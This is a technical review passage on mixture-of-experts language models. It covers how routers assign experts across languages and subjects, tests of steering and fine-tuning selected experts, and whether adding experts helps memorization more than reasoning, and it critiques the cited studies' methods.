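In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the router's probabilities over each passage and measured how far the average for each translation diverged from the average for the English original. The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle ones, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE was trained mostly on English text. In that model, French and Chinese followed this pattern, but most other languages did not.

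Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, measured the Jaccard overlap between the most-used experts for English and for other languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
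| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Even in the middle layers, then, most of the busiest experts for Bengali are not among the busiest for English. Zheng and colleagues go further and describe languages with little training text as using almost entirely different experts from languages with a lot. But they base this on each language's 30 most-used experts out of the model's 6,144, and two languages could differ in those 30 and still share many others.

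*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* tests what these experts do. The researchers masked the experts exclusive to one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gave the model problems in that language from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. These are averages over eight languages:

| Exclusive experts masked | Correct answers | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|
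| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| In early layers | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| In middle layers | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| In late layers | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Masking the early experts made the model misread the problems, and its accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Masking the late experts instead often made it answer in the wrong language. This effect was most striking in French, where language consistency fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. Accuracy in French rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, so the model could evidently still do the mathematics without the experts it needed to write in French.

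The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence that languages share processing there, because those layers have the fewest exclusive experts and so the researchers removed fewer experts from them.

### Does routing more like English improve performance?

If separate experts keep knowledge from passing between languages, a model should do better in languages it routes more like English. Bandarkar and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of all four models they studied. They compared how far each language's routing diverged from English with the model's score in that language on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

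The amount of training text could explain both unusual routing and poor answers. A model trained on little Bambara text will probably represent the language poorly, route it unusually and answer questions about it badly, even if the routing itself does no harm.

Changing the routing is a better test. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that were more active for English mathematics or medicine than for general English text. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model worked in other languages. These are average accuracies over 10 languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine:

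| Model | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, steered | Medicine, original | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

English scores fell slightly in all three models, which suggests that steering corrects a problem specific to the other languages rather than simply making the models better at mathematics. However, the researchers adjusted the method separately for each model and task, and most other interventions they tried made performance worse. Accuracy also fell in some individual cases, such as from 84.8% to 80.4% for Thai in Qwen3.

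*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports that steering routing towards experts associated with English raised scores by an average of 1.9 points across six languages. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. Scores for Japanese and German did not change.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, used English routing as a target during training. They translated the training problems and picked out those that a model solved in English but not in the other language. For these, they added a penalty for differences between the two languages' routing:

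L = L(prediction) + λ KL(r(English) ‖ r(other))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each r lists the router's average probabilities for eight experts important to the task, plus one entry for all the remaining experts. With only two such experts, r might be (0.10, 0.06, 0.84) for English and (0.04, 0.02, 0.94) for Bengali. The divergence is then about 0.06, and training reduces it by sending more Bengali text to those two experts.

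The researchers tested mathematics, logic and general knowledge in six languages. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the routing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.9% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3% | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.1% | 48.7% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning with the penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 combinations of model, task and language, and tied in the other. The results also depended on which layers had the penalty. In Bengali mathematics, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 29.5% without the penalty, 30.2% with it in every layer, and 32.9% with it in the middle layers only.

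This is good evidence that access to the same experts helps knowledge transfer between languages. A useful further control would match each problem's routing to the English routing for a different problem. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from using the mathematics experts more, not from following a successful solution to the same problem.

### What training does to language-specific experts

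Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, continued the training of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. They measured each expert's preference between the two languages as

preference = (h − e) / (h + e)

where h and e are the router's average probabilities for the expert on Hebrew and English text. They counted an expert as language-specific if the result was above 0.1 or below −0.1. By this measure, the share of language-specific experts fell from 56% to 32% in Qwen3 and from 27% to 1% in Nemotron.

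These percentages are unreliable because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the preferences of all experts with the same number across layers, even though those experts are unrelated. If expert 7 has a strong preference for Hebrew in one layer and for English in the next, the average is close to zero and the method counts the two specialized experts as one shared expert.

Comparing the languages layer by layer avoids this problem and also shows convergence. The average cosine similarity between Hebrew and English routing in Nemotron rose from 0.82 to 0.96. The average score on Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0 in Nemotron and from 61.9 to 62.7 in Qwen3. But we would expect training on Hebrew to improve these scores anyway, so shared routing may not have caused the gains.

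In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens, with equal numbers of documents in English and each of six other languages. Before this training, the model sent all the other languages to much the same experts in the last layer. Afterward, routing in the last layers differed more between these languages, while differences in the middle layers hardly changed. Languages that shared more tokens tended to have more similar routing, and token overlap predicted this similarity better than language family did.

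English remained distinct from most of the other languages, but its score on Belebele still fell from 59% to 39%, while the other six languages gained between 0 and 5.5 points. On a simpler grammar test, English fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. Training updated the whole model, so the harm to reading comprehension could have come through attention or the embeddings as well as the experts.

### Similar languages interfere more

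Another experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence of interference. They trained copies of the seven-language model on 800 million tokens of one new language each. They trained every weight in one set of copies, and only the routers and selected experts in the last two layers in the other. The selected experts were those that specialized in the most similar of the original seven languages, plus five per layer that were heavily used in all seven.

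The table shows how many points the models lost on languages they already knew, measured by a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair:

| New language | Most similar known language | Loss in the similar language, all weights trained | Average loss in the other six, all weights trained | Loss in the similar language, selected experts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Spanish | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
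| Estonian | Finnish | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Marathi | Hindi | 7.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Slovak | Czech | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 6.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

In five of the six cases, performance dropped most on the similar language. These pairs share vocabulary and generally have similar routing, so training on one changes more of what the other depends on. Sharing can therefore hurt as well as help, as the calculation for a single training step predicts.

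Training only selected experts reduced the damage to the similar language, but the models also learned less. They averaged 84.5% in the new languages, compared with 93.2% when the researchers trained every weight. Some of the protection may therefore come from learning less.

Marathi was an exception to the protection. Training only selected experts on Marathi lowered Russian from 96.0% to 71.1% and Czech from 94.0% to 74.4%, whereas training every weight left both within a point of their original scores. The damage could have spread through selected experts that every language used, but the sets selected for the other five new languages also included such experts.

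### What happens when only a domain's experts are trained?

*Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) introduced expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), which trains only the experts most relevant to a task. ESFT selects these experts by the average weight the router gives them or the share of tokens they receive. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only model tested, tasks from different domains used distinct combinations of experts, and ESFT matched or exceeded full fine-tuning with far fewer resources.

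Languages give a less favorable comparison with full fine-tuning. When Khandelwal and colleagues used 300 million tokens per new language, the grammar scores averaged as follows:

| What the researchers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Random experts | 73.8% |
| Experts favored by the similar language | 78.7% |
| The same, plus experts busy in all languages | 83.6% |
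| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Adding the experts that every language used helped about as much as choosing language-specific experts instead of random ones. A larger set of language-specific experts averaged only 77.7%, so training more experts does not explain the improvement. The new languages seem to have benefited from mechanisms that the known languages already shared.

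Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing experts and kept the router and everything else frozen. Under these conditions, training cannot affect a language that never uses the chosen experts. Their method, RISE, favors experts specific to a language in the early and late layers and experts common to all languages in the middle. These are scores for answering questions about Bengali passages, based on word overlap with the correct answers:

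| Experts trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 36.0 |
| Random | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| Most used for Bengali | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| Chosen by ESFT | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Chosen by RISE | 54.2 | 46.9 |

Training randomly chosen experts gave most of RISE's gain in Qwen3, and training the most-used experts did better than RISE in Phi-3.5-MoE. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The results show that training a small part of a model can help, but they don't establish that it has to be a particular part.

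Other abilities changed little. After the training on Bengali, Qwen3's scores on four English tests of knowledge, science and common sense changed by at most about one point. By contrast, when the researchers used LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights, Phi-3.5-MoE's accuracy on Thai mathematics fell from 26.5% to 10.0%.

Qwen3's accuracy on Bengali mathematics also rose, from 46% to 55%, after training only on questions about passages. The low starting score makes this apparent transfer from reading to mathematics within one language doubtful. Bandarkar and colleagues measured 77.6% for the same model on the same problems, so Zheng and colleagues' set-up may have hidden much of its ability. Zheng and colleagues describe responses that were cut short or repeated the question, and training could have fixed those faults without improving the model's mathematics.

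Zheng and colleagues removed the chosen experts to check whether they were specific to Bengali. Qwen3's Bengali score fell from 54.2 to 1.0, but Telugu also fell from 60.4 to 7.8 and Korean from 47.8 to 12.5. English rose slightly. The experts appear to serve a group of languages that the model routes differently from English. This may also explain why training these experts on Bengali slightly improved Telugu.

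### Do more experts help knowledge more than reasoning?

Transfer between subjects may depend on what the model has learned. A fact about contract law is of little use in chemistry, but a general method of reasoning could help in both. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) asked whether adding experts improves memorization and reasoning equally.

They first analyzed models with a single layer. For a mixture of K experts to have the same total number of parameters as an ordinary model, its width (the length of its hidden state) has to shrink:

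width of the mixture = width of the ordinary model / √K

With 64 experts, it is an eighth as wide. A proof shows that below a certain width, no number of experts is enough to decide whether two points in a network are connected by a path of two steps. Memorization is different because the router can divide the examples among the experts, so each expert stores only its own share.

Small trained models behaved the same way. When Jelassi and colleagues had them memorize phone books with up to 3 million entries, how much they could memorize depended on their total number of parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts were active. When the models had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points, adding experts did not reliably help, but making the models wider did.

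The researchers then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. Mixtures matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions but did worse on mathematics and common-sense reasoning, where active parameters predicted performance better than total parameters did. The larger mixtures also had a wider gap between their scores on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests more memorization.

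*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) adds two qualifications. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Memorization improved with more parameters, while reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a ratio of 20. Adding experts until it has 40 billion parameters lowers the ratio to 5, so it may need more training text to reason equally well.

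Sparse models can still reason well. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and solves 95% of the English problems in MGSM. The results above concern the effect of adding experts at a given size and amount of training.

The results of Jelassi and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues are consistent with a division in which routed experts store many separate facts and all subjects use the same active parts of the model to reason. If so, training in one subject would transfer reasoning skill to other subjects more readily than knowledge. But both studies measured how performance changes with a model's size and shape, and did not identify which experts do the reasoning or whether different subjects use the same ones.

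### From languages to subjects

Evidence about transfer between languages does not directly apply to transfer between subjects. A mathematics problem in Bengali has the same solution as its English translation, so a model can reuse its processing once it has interpreted the question. Legal and biology texts in English share most of their grammar and common words but require different knowledge.

In a small comparison of subjects, Bandarkar and colleagues found the opposite of the pattern for languages. The routing of mathematical and medical text differed most from that of general text in the middle layers, where routing is most similar across languages, though the effect was weaker. Deng and colleagues report something similar for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They listed the experts that each task used more than general text did. The lists for mathematics in English, Chinese and Spanish overlapped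 by 0.46 on average, while those for English mathematics and MMLU's general knowledge questions overlapped by 0.05, slightly below the 0.07 expected by chance.

These results suggest that what a model learns about mathematics in English may transfer more easily to mathematics in Spanish than to law. But the lists include only the experts most distinctive of each task, and two tasks can share many experts that are not listed. The tasks also differ in format, since one requires worked solutions and the other multiple-choice answers.

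Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts that specialized in both a subject and languages other than English, and found none. They take this as a sign that models separate language from subject skills. However, they had few candidates, so they might have found no overlap by chance. When they steered Qwen3, they chose 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in its middle layers. If 100 of the 3,584 had specialized in other languages, the expected overlap by chance would be only about 0.6 experts.

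Using completely separate experts for each subject would not prevent transfer between subjects. Suppose training on mathematical proofs teaches an attention layer to find the earlier statement that a conclusion depends on. The same layer could help the model connect a clause in a contract with a definition several pages earlier, even though different experts process the two texts. Training can also change what later experts receive by changing the vectors that early experts add to the residual stream.

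There is no established equivalent of the multilingual studies for transfer between subjects. The steering tests by Do and colleagues stayed within the same subjects, and Wang and colleagues did not report how putting retrained experts back into EMO affected other subjects. To fill this gap, researchers could train a model in one subject and relate the change in its performance on every other subject to the experts that subject shares with the first.

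EMO and its matched standard model would be a good first comparison because they differ in how much subjects share experts. Researchers could train both on the same mathematical text and test them on physics, programming, medicine and law. If separating subjects prevents interference, EMO should lose less in the subjects that mathematics training harms. Separation might also block transfer, in which case EMO should gain less in the subjects that the training helps. The same experiment could show both effects in different subjects.

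To find which parts of the model are responsible for any transfer, the researchers could repeat the training twice, first updating only the routed experts and then updating everything except them. If training on mathematics still improved performance on physics with the routed experts frozen, the improvement would have to come through attention or other shared parts of the model.
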